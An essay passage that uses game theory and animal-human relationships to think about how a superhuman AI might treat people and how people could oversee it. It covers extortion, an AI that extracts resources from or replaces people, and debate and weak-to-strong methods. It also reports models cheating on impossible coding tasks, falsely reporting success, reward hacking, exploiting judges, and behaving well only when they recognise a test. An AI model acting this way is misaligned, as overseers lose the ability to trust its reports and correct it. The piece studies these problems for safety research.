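A partner that understands the extortion can refuse to cooperate. Both players then get 1 a round, which lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 and the extortioner's by 2.73. The partner accepts this loss in the hope that the extortioner will offer a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing.

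Refusal works only if the extortioner notices and is willing to change. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped responding, or "gone to lunch" as Press and Dyson put it, the partner who refuses just loses points. The extortioner must also have something to lose. An experimenter loses very little when a bonobo refuses to trade tokens, whereas a tourist loses a lot if a macaque keeps their phone.

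The extortioner's power comes from sticking to a rule, and a weaker partner can do that too. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, identify "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns most by being fair. One example is a generous strategy that Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes. A player using it can make sure that it falls short of 3 points by twice as much as the other player does. Combining this rule with the extortioner's gives these long-run scores:

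| Extortion factor | Extortioner | Unbending partner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |

An extortioner that adjusts its factor to raise its own score will therefore lower the factor to 1. But if the extortioner never adjusts, the unbending partner gets 1.40, less than the 1.91 it would get by giving in. The result depends on which player is more stubborn, not which is more intelligent.

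A weaker partner may be able to limit exploitation by following a fixed rule, even if it does not understand the stronger partner. A dog that always stops working after a beating could teach its owner not to beat it. But the dog must be hard to replace, because an owner who can easily get another dog has no reason to learn.

### Extortion in evolving populations

Extortion does worse when successful strategies spread through a population, because extortioners then meet each other. If each of two players insists on gaining twice as much as the other, neither can gain anything.

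Shulman describes a tournament in which Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered an extortioner with a factor of 2 against other strategies. It outscored its opponent in more matches than any other strategy except "always defect", but finished second to last on total points. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, never beats an opponent over a long match. It does well in tournaments because it often reaches mutual cooperation.

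In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which players copy strategies that score well. Extortion persisted only in very small populations (up to about ten players with their settings), where a player can get ahead by hurting its few rivals more than itself. In larger populations, extortioners helped cooperation to start by displacing players that always defected, but more cooperative strategies then replaced the extortioners. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (2013) similarly found that selection favours generous strategies over extortionate ones.

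Cooperation also did better in large populations in more recent simulations. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) found that populations of 1,000 reached the highest possible average payoff in every version of the prisoner's dilemma tested, as long as new strategies appeared often enough. Populations of 100 often did not. Cooperation usually collapses when players drift into forgiving everything, which lets defectors take over. In a large population, a mixture of strategies slows this drift.

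Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. Christian Hilbe and colleagues had people play against fixed computer strategies. The people cooperated half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so generosity earned the computer more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite, and suggests that people in the earlier experiment had too little opportunity to learn. People may resist extortion at first and give in once they see that resistance doesn't work.

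Extortion fails within a single population because extortioners meet other extortioners. This does not protect cows, because a farmer who exploits them never has to face the same treatment. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated two separate populations, a host species and the microbes that live inside it. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. The hosts had the advantage because they adapted more slowly, so the microbes adjusted to them.

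The model applies when both sides can withhold cooperation and neither controls how the other reproduces. Farming meets neither condition, because a chicken can't refuse to grow and a farmer decides which cows breed. The model therefore doesn't imply that livestock should be able to extort farmers, even though animals evolve more slowly than farming methods change.

### Thompson's model of a superintelligence

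The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies a similar argument to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans. In the model it cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips, but people own the zinc. Thompson describes four situations, each worse for people than the one before:

1. **People can punish theft.** The AI will buy zinc if it expects people to punish it for stealing. They will do so only if punishing it costs them less than putting up with the theft.
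2. **People can flee to rivals.** The AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to an area where another AI would take less. The local AI takes only some of the zinc, so that they stay.
3. **People can't leave, but the AI has a lasting stake in what they produce.** If it took everything, they would have no reason to keep producing zinc. It therefore takes a share each year, like a tax.
4. **The AI gets only one chance to take anything.** People produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance.

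In both the second and third situations, the AI compares a large gain now with smaller gains later. Suppose it can take 4 every year, or take 10 now and then get only 1 a year. The patient choice pays if

*d* × (10 − 1) ≥ 10 − 4,

so *d* must be at least two thirds. If theft left the AI with nothing in later years, this would be the same as the condition for the hunter and the dog.

The third situation differs from that of the chained dog, which patience couldn't protect. People in Thompson's model produce less when they lose more, even though they can't leave. Under the earlier assumptions, the dog's work never suffered, so the hunter could take 3 from every hunt for ever.

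Producing less may not protect people much from an AI that takes a share of their output. Suppose they would produce 10 units if the AI took nothing, and production falls in a straight line to zero as the AI's share rises to 100%. The AI gets the most by taking 50%. People then produce 5 units and keep 2.5, a quarter of what they would have without the AI. Even a perfectly patient AI would choose this rate.

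Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. That is plausible, but *d* also depends on whether the AI expects to keep its position. An AI that expected a newer system to replace it next year might take what it could now, just as a hunter might cheat a dying dog. Some researchers favour building AI to care only about the short term, because it would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to leave people anything.

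Payment in advance is based on Peter Leeson's research on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. It works in the model because the AI can't steal zinc that people haven't yet produced, but the AI could still take the mine. Although people can decide not to work, they can't hide the land, water and energy they already use, and a strong enough AI might prefer those to anything people offered to make.

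### Three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything it can, requires three conditions to hold at the same time:

- People can't credibly punish the AI.
- People have no way to leave.
- The AI is short-sighted.

This argument usefully corrects the idea that a powerful and uncaring partner must destroy the weaker one. But it also depends on people producing something that the AI wants and can't get more cheaply another way. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to opportunity cost. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, it might leave the mining to them and spend its own time on engineering that they can't do.

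Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But being willing to pay doesn't mean they have anything the AI wants. A family of mice would give a great deal to stop a farmer ploughing up their nest, but they have nothing the farmer wants.

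### What a lasting stake does for livestock

Livestock are a good test of Thompson's third situation. Cattle can't punish a farmer or leave the farm, but the farmer wants the herd to produce milk next year. As the model predicts, farmers feed and vaccinate their herds, and they keep enough animals to breed from even when the price of beef rises.

The herd survives, but its members may live badly and die young, like meat chickens slaughtered at about six weeks. A lasting stake in the herd gives the farmer a reason to care about each animal only as far as it affects what the herd produces. An unwanted male dairy calf adds almost nothing to that output, so killing it can be worthwhile even for a farmer who plans to keep cows for another 40 years.

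Even a patient farmer makes only those improvements that eventually pay for themselves. Suppose better housing costs a farmer 4 a year for each cow and raises the value of the cow's milk by 3. The farmer loses 1 per cow every year, however much they care about the future and however much the cow would enjoy the housing.

In discussing slavery, Thompson says that a patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could take from them over time, and that this would protect them against "gratuitous cruelty". That seems right, but most harm to farm animals isn't gratuitous. Farmers crowd chickens together and breed them to grow fast because it saves money.

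The more a weaker partner's output depends on its willing effort, the more its owner has to care about how it feels. People might do better than chickens under an exploitative owner, because more of their work depends on effort and skill. Pain doesn't stop a chicken from putting on weight, but it may lead an engineer to design a bad bridge. Working animals are somewhere in between. A detection dog, for example, searches less well for a handler it doesn't know.

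### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues that people misunderstand the case of ants when they say a superintelligence would not trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes, finding leaks in walls or chasing pests off crops. People can't force ants to do this work, because all they can do to ants is kill them or take their crumbs.

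Grace estimates the cost of hiring ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. Attracting them away from foraging might raise their wages to $5 a day. A colony could move about 70 grams a day, judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, which is more than the 50 grams or so of crumbs that might fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

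According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell them what they want or what they would offer in return. An ant may also lack the memory to keep an agreement. Even a simple exchange would help both sides. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, they would put down less poison. An AI could talk to people, so an inability to communicate would not prevent trade in the same way.

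The animals that do work with people support part of this argument. A honeyguide and a honey hunter share only a few calls, but those are enough for them to find honey together. Dogs learn their jobs through rewards, without anyone explaining the work. Trade therefore seems to need very little shared understanding, and a large difference in intelligence doesn't rule it out. But these cases also show that a partner who can communicate can still get a poor deal.

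Communication is only half of Grace's explanation, because the ants also have to be able to do something that people can't easily do themselves. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, and that people would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. But she argues that people might keep some niche uses for a while, and that even someone with no skills can be worth paying to move out of the way. The second argument holds only as long as paying people is cheaper than removing them.

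### Replacing the weaker partner

Many economists would answer that people don't have to be best at anything. The principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

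| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs but still saves an hour by trading. Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of attempts to build superintelligence, doesn't dispute this, but he objects that the calculation compares trade only with leaving Sylvania alone. Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land and growing its own wheat there.

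Yudkowsky notes that after cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and people sent many of them to glue factories. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that assigning tasks by comparative advantage maximises output but doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on.

An AI's lasting stake in human output would also weaken if AI could produce the same things without people. In *Discussion*, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) comment on Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy with advanced AI, in which growth no longer depends on human labour and is driven by more computing power. An AI in such an economy would lose little if people stopped working.

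Patience can work against the weaker partner when the stronger one is able to replace it. Suppose a stronger partner earns 2 a year from a weaker one. For a one-off cost of 10, it could use the same land and energy to run machines that earn it 2.5 a year. The extra income is worth 0.5/(1 − *d*), so replacing the weaker partner is worthwhile only if the stronger partner's discount factor, *d*, is above 0.95.

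A stronger partner's patience protects the weaker one from theft but not from replacement. This weakens Henry Thompson's argument that a long-lived AI would have good reason to look after people. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly argues that the longer the future an AI expects, the worse the odds it would accept when rebelling to take everything. On this view, people who are already protected can expect an AI to trade with them, but trade doesn't make unprotected people any safer.

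The main uncertainty is how difficult the one-off task of replacing people would be for an AI. People are already here, can repair themselves and know how to run the power stations and mines that an AI would depend on at first, so they could be hard to replace for some time. But an AI could make the task easier by building robots, and people might help because the robots would be useful to them too.

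### Redesigning the weaker partner

A stronger partner that can change the weaker one may not need to replace it. Breeders have made chickens grow faster, for example, and this has given the birds painful legs. In the model of sharing, faster growth should make the birds safer because the farmer earns more from each one, but the farmer's income and the chicken's welfare depend on different things.

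Redesigning the weaker partner can also remove its ability to refuse. Each of these models assumes that the weaker partner wants certain things and will leave, stop working or produce less if it doesn't get them. But breeders can change what an animal wants, as Belyaev's team did with foxes. A fox that bites when someone reaches into its cage can make that person more careful. The team's tame foxes no longer wanted to bite, whether or not people had started treating them better.

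## What carries over to human oversight of superhuman AI

Belyaev's team decided which foxes would breed, whereas people who build AI are designing a partner that may become more capable than they are. Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of the models' work, so they need those judgements to stay reliable when the work becomes too difficult for people to judge unaided.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists scalable oversight among its research priorities. AISI's *Cognitive Science* defines this as the problem of correctly rewarding what an AI does when people can't efficiently judge it. Usually, a model produces text, code or actions, human raters say which they prefer, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. But a rater may be unable to tell from reading a long program whether it will run. Methods for scalable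 oversight try to replace such a hard judgement with easier ones. For example, a second AI could point out possible faults in the program, or two AI systems could argue about it in front of the rater.

A rater's mistakes can do more damage than a dog's. A dog that follows a person's misleading pointing gesture misses a treat, but when raters prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident, training teaches the model to sound confident. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, similarly learned to read his questioners instead of learning to add.

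### Which AI work people can check by its results

Checking outcomes works well for a dog because an empty cup is obvious and does little harm. People can check some AI work just as easily. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, and anyone can run a program to see whether it sorts a list. Neither check requires knowing how the AI found the answer or whether it means well.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus, even though it's hard to define exactly what makes it one. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong. One of these may be deciding whether a large collection of experiments shows that a new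 AI model is safe.

Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They could safely be wrong for decades while they kept testing. But nobody can safely find out whether a powerful AI is dangerous by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Russell's chicken had the same problem, because the only observation that would have settled what its keeper intended was fatal. AI researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the danger.

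Even a crisp check can fail if an AI can pass it without doing the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The developers could spot the false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible, but an ordinary user would not know this.

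### Letting two AI systems argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when the opponent is looking for flaws. The judge then has to follow the argument but doesn't have to find the answer alone. Dogs had no such help when two people pointed at different cups, because neither person could explain to the dog why the other was wrong.

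In 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran experiments with human debaters and found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, or by making complicated arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. In later experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without this advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

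Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of them began with a false belief about the wider topic. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people in total, and the main results were:

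| What the judges got | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the first and last of these changes were statistically reliable. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to oversee AI. The evidence for this is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests, because the judges who heard a debate started below 50%. Simply dropping their old beliefs and guessing would have raised them to 50%. The judges who heard a single AI started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have improved their score. The two groups ended about nine points apart, and with roughly a hundred people per experiment, that gap could be due to chance.

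Debate did not consistently help AI judges, so companies that want AI to do the judging can't assume it will. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically reliable.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the style of an argument shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not the argument supported the right answer. The judges in the first row of the table beat guessing by about the same amount.

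Researchers have also used debate to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. In another experiment, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

A larger gap in ability makes oversight harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. At a given gap in ability, debate worked best, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger. Debate may therefore help least when an AI is far more capable than the people overseeing it, which is when they most need help.

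### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate is meant to improve the judge, while researchers studying weak-to-strong generalisation ask whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from a teacher that is often wrong. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models could outperform their teachers, which *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes to the strong models' better internal representations of the subject.

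Researchers often measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score here is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 75% of the gap.

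More recent methods try to be more selective about what they take from the weak teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes estimating, before training begins, which of the teacher's answers to trust. *Allspark* (2026) describes methods that pass on only what changed in a weak model as it learned, not all of its behavior. A weak model may have learned something worth passing on even if many of its answers are still poor.

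Similarly, a guide dog acts on what its owner needs when it ignores a mistaken command to walk in front of a car. But the dog's instructor can see the car and tell that the dog was right. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalisation likewise have the correct answers, so they can tell when the student was right to depart from its teacher. People overseeing a superhuman AI often wouldn't have the answers, so if it ignored their instructions, they couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake or the AI had aims of its own.

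### AI systems that make the same mistakes

A dog that can compare two people has some protection if one of them misleads it. People can similarly ask one AI to check another, which works best if the two make different mistakes. If three AI reviewers each miss 10% of serious flaws and their mistakes are independent, only one serious flaw in 1,000 will get past all three.

Now suppose all three reviewers share a blind spot that covers 5% of flaws. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but about 50 flaws in 1,000 now get past all three. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot can't reduce this below 50.

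Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems may share many blind spots because developers train them on the same data in similar ways and often run many copies of one model. For example, AI systems might write ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model has no hidden aims. Together, the papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they may be little stronger than a single paper if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models work. Human reviewers share biases too, but a company can at least hire people with different training.

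Some of Carro's results suggest that variety helps panels of AI judges. When the judges on a panel were all alike, a judge that alone had the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one. In mixed panels, this pattern reversed. Even so, no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

The two debaters in that experiment were copies of the same model, so neither could point out a flaw that both missed. If they shared a hidden aim, each might also have a reason not to expose it.

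### Mistaking intelligence for goodwill

People also have to judge whether an AI means well. Myers and Everett, who ran nine studies with 3,895 people in the UK, found that people tend to infer this from the AI's intelligence. In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom going from very low to superhuman intelligence after a breakthrough. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

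After the change, participants rated the AI or the man, Tom, as understanding moral norms better and also as having more desire to help others, avoid harm and be fair. The increase in perceived desire was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom. Participants also trusted the AI more, but their trust in Tom didn't reliably increase.

People kept some of their caution. Ratings of danger varied between the studies, and in the last one, people expected greater intelligence to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The studies measured what people said about an imaginary AI after reading a short description, so the results don't show what people would let a real one do.

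Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written about the mistake of inferring morality from intelligence, asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The inference does have some basis. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models today agree more closely with human moral judgements, but attribute this to the work developers put into safety training. Someone who trusts a model because it is clever will therefore be wrong when a developer skips that work.

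*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI can sound warm and confident without being competent. It could also sound warm without meaning well, so even if Hinton's maternal AI were possible, people would need a way to tell it from one that only pretended to care. The paper suggests judging human-AI partnerships by whether people delegate and check at the right times, because people may approve of an AI they should have checked.

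### Tests that an AI may recognise

When Fred Helfers rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs, the dog doesn't know it is taking a test. But AI models increasingly pick up signs that someone may be testing them. A model that behaves well only in tests would look the same during those tests as one that always behaves well.

Passing tests is weaker evidence that an AI is safe if an unsafe AI can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is unsafe, that a safe AI passes every test, and that an unsafe one fails half of the tests it mistakes for real situations. If an unsafe AI never recognises a test, ten passes in a row reduce the chance that the AI is unsafe to about 0.01%. If an unsafe AI recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, ten passes reduce the chance only to about 6%.

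Using AI to write the tests could make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI doing research that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, where the model being tested can read it. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. Models may also pick up subtler clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for.

Hidden tests may carry over better as a check on human overseers. AISI notes that someone who audits an AI's actions may see almost nothing wrong for long periods and so struggle to stay alert. Airport baggage screeners have the same problem, and some airports deal with it by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images. People could likewise insert known examples of harmful AI behaviour among the actions an auditor reviews. This would show how often the auditor misses them, just as hidden explosives do for dogs and handlers. It wouldn't matter whether the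 AI recognised the examples, because the auditor is the one being tested.

### What outside reviewers can add

Welfare inspectors can protect a chicken that can't judge its farmer, and independent experts could do something similar for people who can't judge an AI. For example, they could check a company's report that its newest model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The experts might agree with the company's conclusion but not with its reasons. The company might credit its safety training, while the experts decide that the model is safe mainly because it can't yet do much harm. That reason would stop applying as models improved, just as a puppy that is safe because it is too small to hurt anyone may not be safe as an adult.

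Outside experts can judge only what an AI company shows them. Unless a law lets them demand records or penalise the company, they have less power than an animal welfare inspector.

### People as breeders

Unlike dogs, people design their more capable partner, the AI. In this respect, they are more like a breeder selecting dogs than a dog following a pointing hand.

AI developers have finer control than Belyaev had. His team could only choose among the foxes that were born, and then had to wait for the next generation. During training, developers choose what the AI sees and what they reward, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit. AI models also learn ideas that foxes can't understand, such as human welfare, from what people have written, so developers can try to link a model's behaviour to those ideas. Understanding an idea doesn't guarantee that a model will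 care about it.

Breeding also shows how selection can go wrong. Farmers bred chickens to be heavier, and the birds also developed painful legs. If developers select AI models for pleasing people, they may get dishonesty along with helpfulness, as happens when a model learns to flatter.

Selecting for tameness is also easier when the animal can't fake it. Belyaev's team could put a hand into a cage and see whether the fox bit. An AI that understood the test could behave well until people deployed it. This difference probably matters more than developers having finer control over an AI than breeders have over an animal, because that control is useful only if developers can tell what kind of AI they have produced.

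The essay *Are We Their Chimps?* compares people's relationship to superhuman AI with chimpanzees' relationship to people. It argues that an AI trained on human knowledge would see people as its predecessors, identify with them and protect them. One reader objected that people will build superintelligent AI, whereas chimpanzees did not build people. The same reader pointed out that people readily sacrifice chimpanzees' interests to the many things they care about more. The second objection is stronger, because it shows that people could fare badly even if the comparison holds.

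### Language, records and speed

People have language, written records and institutions, which no animal in these experiments had. Russell's chicken could not read about what happened to earlier chickens. A person who catches an AI lying can warn millions of others, and a government can order the company to withdraw the AI.

The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that cleverer animals don't generally dominate less clever ones; leopards, for example, sometimes kill chimpanzees. It suggests that people may have come to dominate other species because they pass on knowledge and cooperate in large groups, and not simply because each person is cleverer than a chimpanzee. If so, people have already crossed the most important threshold, and a more intelligent AI might not have the same advantage over them that they have over chimpanzees.

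Language and records seem to be people's greatest advantage over other animals, but AI systems can use them too, and may be much better than people at accumulating knowledge. They learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person needs 20 or 30 years to become an expert, while a company can copy an expert AI in minutes. People will also probably use AI to run more of their institutions, which would make those institutions a weaker check on it.

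AI also changes quickly, so people have less time to adapt to it than animals have had to adapt to people. Dogs have had thousands of years, and young macaques have years to learn how to bargain. Companies often replace an AI model within months, and a good record with one model may not apply to the next.

One plan for keeping up is to have each AI help check a slightly more capable successor. This keeps the gap small at each step, but errors can build up. If each safety judgement has a 97% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, ten in a row have about a 74% chance of all being right. One wrong approval could also put an unsafe AI in charge of checking the next one. But people can release new models more slowly to give themselves longer to check each one, whereas dogs couldn't ask people to change more slowly.

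People can also refuse to use an AI they distrust, much as a honeyguide can ignore someone with the wrong call. Refusing works best while people have alternatives and AI companies need their business. It would protect people less against the kind of AI that Thompson and Grace discuss if that AI no longer needed anything people could offer.

### The Shepherd Test

Some researchers use the way people treat animals to ask how a powerful AI would treat those weaker than itself. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes the Shepherd Test, named after the shepherd who looks after a flock but sometimes kills a sheep. The test would examine whether an AI cares for weaker agents, controls them, uses them for its own ends, and can morally justify what it does.

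In the paper's main example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that malfunctions, and a simulated pet that needs recharging. The household robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs, and it has no rules for how to treat the others. It might free the cleaning robot, or leave the pet without power to save electricity.

The formal version scores the AI from 0 to 1 on four measures: how much it uses the weaker agents, how much it controls them, how much it cares for them without gaining from it, and how highly it values its own survival. To pass, an AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and survival, and its care score must fall between a lower and an upper limit.

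Passing is therefore not a sign that an AI is safe. A farmer who controls a flock, sends lambs to slaughter and is fairly kind to them could pass, but someone who refused to exploit animals would fail. Bouneffouf and colleagues also say an AI that passed would avoid "domesticating" people, but nothing in the formula ensures this. The formula also leaves out moral justification, which they call crucial.

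The household scenario is more useful than the pass mark. People could learn something from how an AI treats weaker systems before it has power over people. But the AI might treat people differently from a toy robot, or behave well because it suspected it was being tested.

### People as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, reverses the roles and treats the AI as the dog. Wood focuses on AI in areas such as medicine and war, where mistakes can quickly kill people. Soldiers and police officers work successfully with dogs, even though people can't see inside a dog's mind and a well-trained dog can still do something unexpected. Wood therefore wants people who use such AI to think of themselves as "handlers", who need long experience with a particular system and remain responsible for what it does.

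Training affects how a system does a task as well as whether it can. If you tell a hunting retriever and a guide dog to fetch something, both may succeed, but the retriever will rush off while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Wood thinks the same is true of AI systems, and that a handler who knows a system well can sense when something is wrong.

Wood accepts several limits to the comparison between dogs and AI. One dog's mistake affects one place, but a fault in a networked AI can spread to many machines at once. An AI doesn't panic as a dog might, but it can fail because someone corrupted its training data. People can also grow too attached to robots. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, although such robots are meant to spare soldiers that kind of risk.

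The proposal makes clear who is responsible when an AI does harm, and it suits systems that are better than people at a narrow task, as a detection dog is at smelling. But the evidence from detection dogs gives little support for relying on a handler's intuition about the system. All the explosives teams that Karpinsky and colleagues tested failed to meet the standard, even though the handlers knew their dogs. A superhuman AI would be a harder case, because it could learn what reassures its handler.

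### Testing the transfer

Nobody seems to have tested whether the mechanisms that protect animals help people oversee AI. The Shepherd Test and Wood's proposal are both conceptual. Experiments on debate measure how well people judge AI, but not whether a method borrowed from work with animals improves those judgements.

An experiment could test whether people can protect themselves from an AI adviser that waits for the right moment to mislead them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying oversight with tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, so that researchers know the right answers. Non-experts could work through a series of these tasks with an AI adviser. One group would see only its advice, a second would also see the right answer after each task, and a third would also get occasional planted errors to keep them alert. The researchers would tell the AI to give good advice until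 a few valuable tasks near the end, and then to mislead. They could then compare how often each group caught the misleading advice. If the AI misled people at random instead, the experiment would test only whether they can recognise an unreliable adviser.
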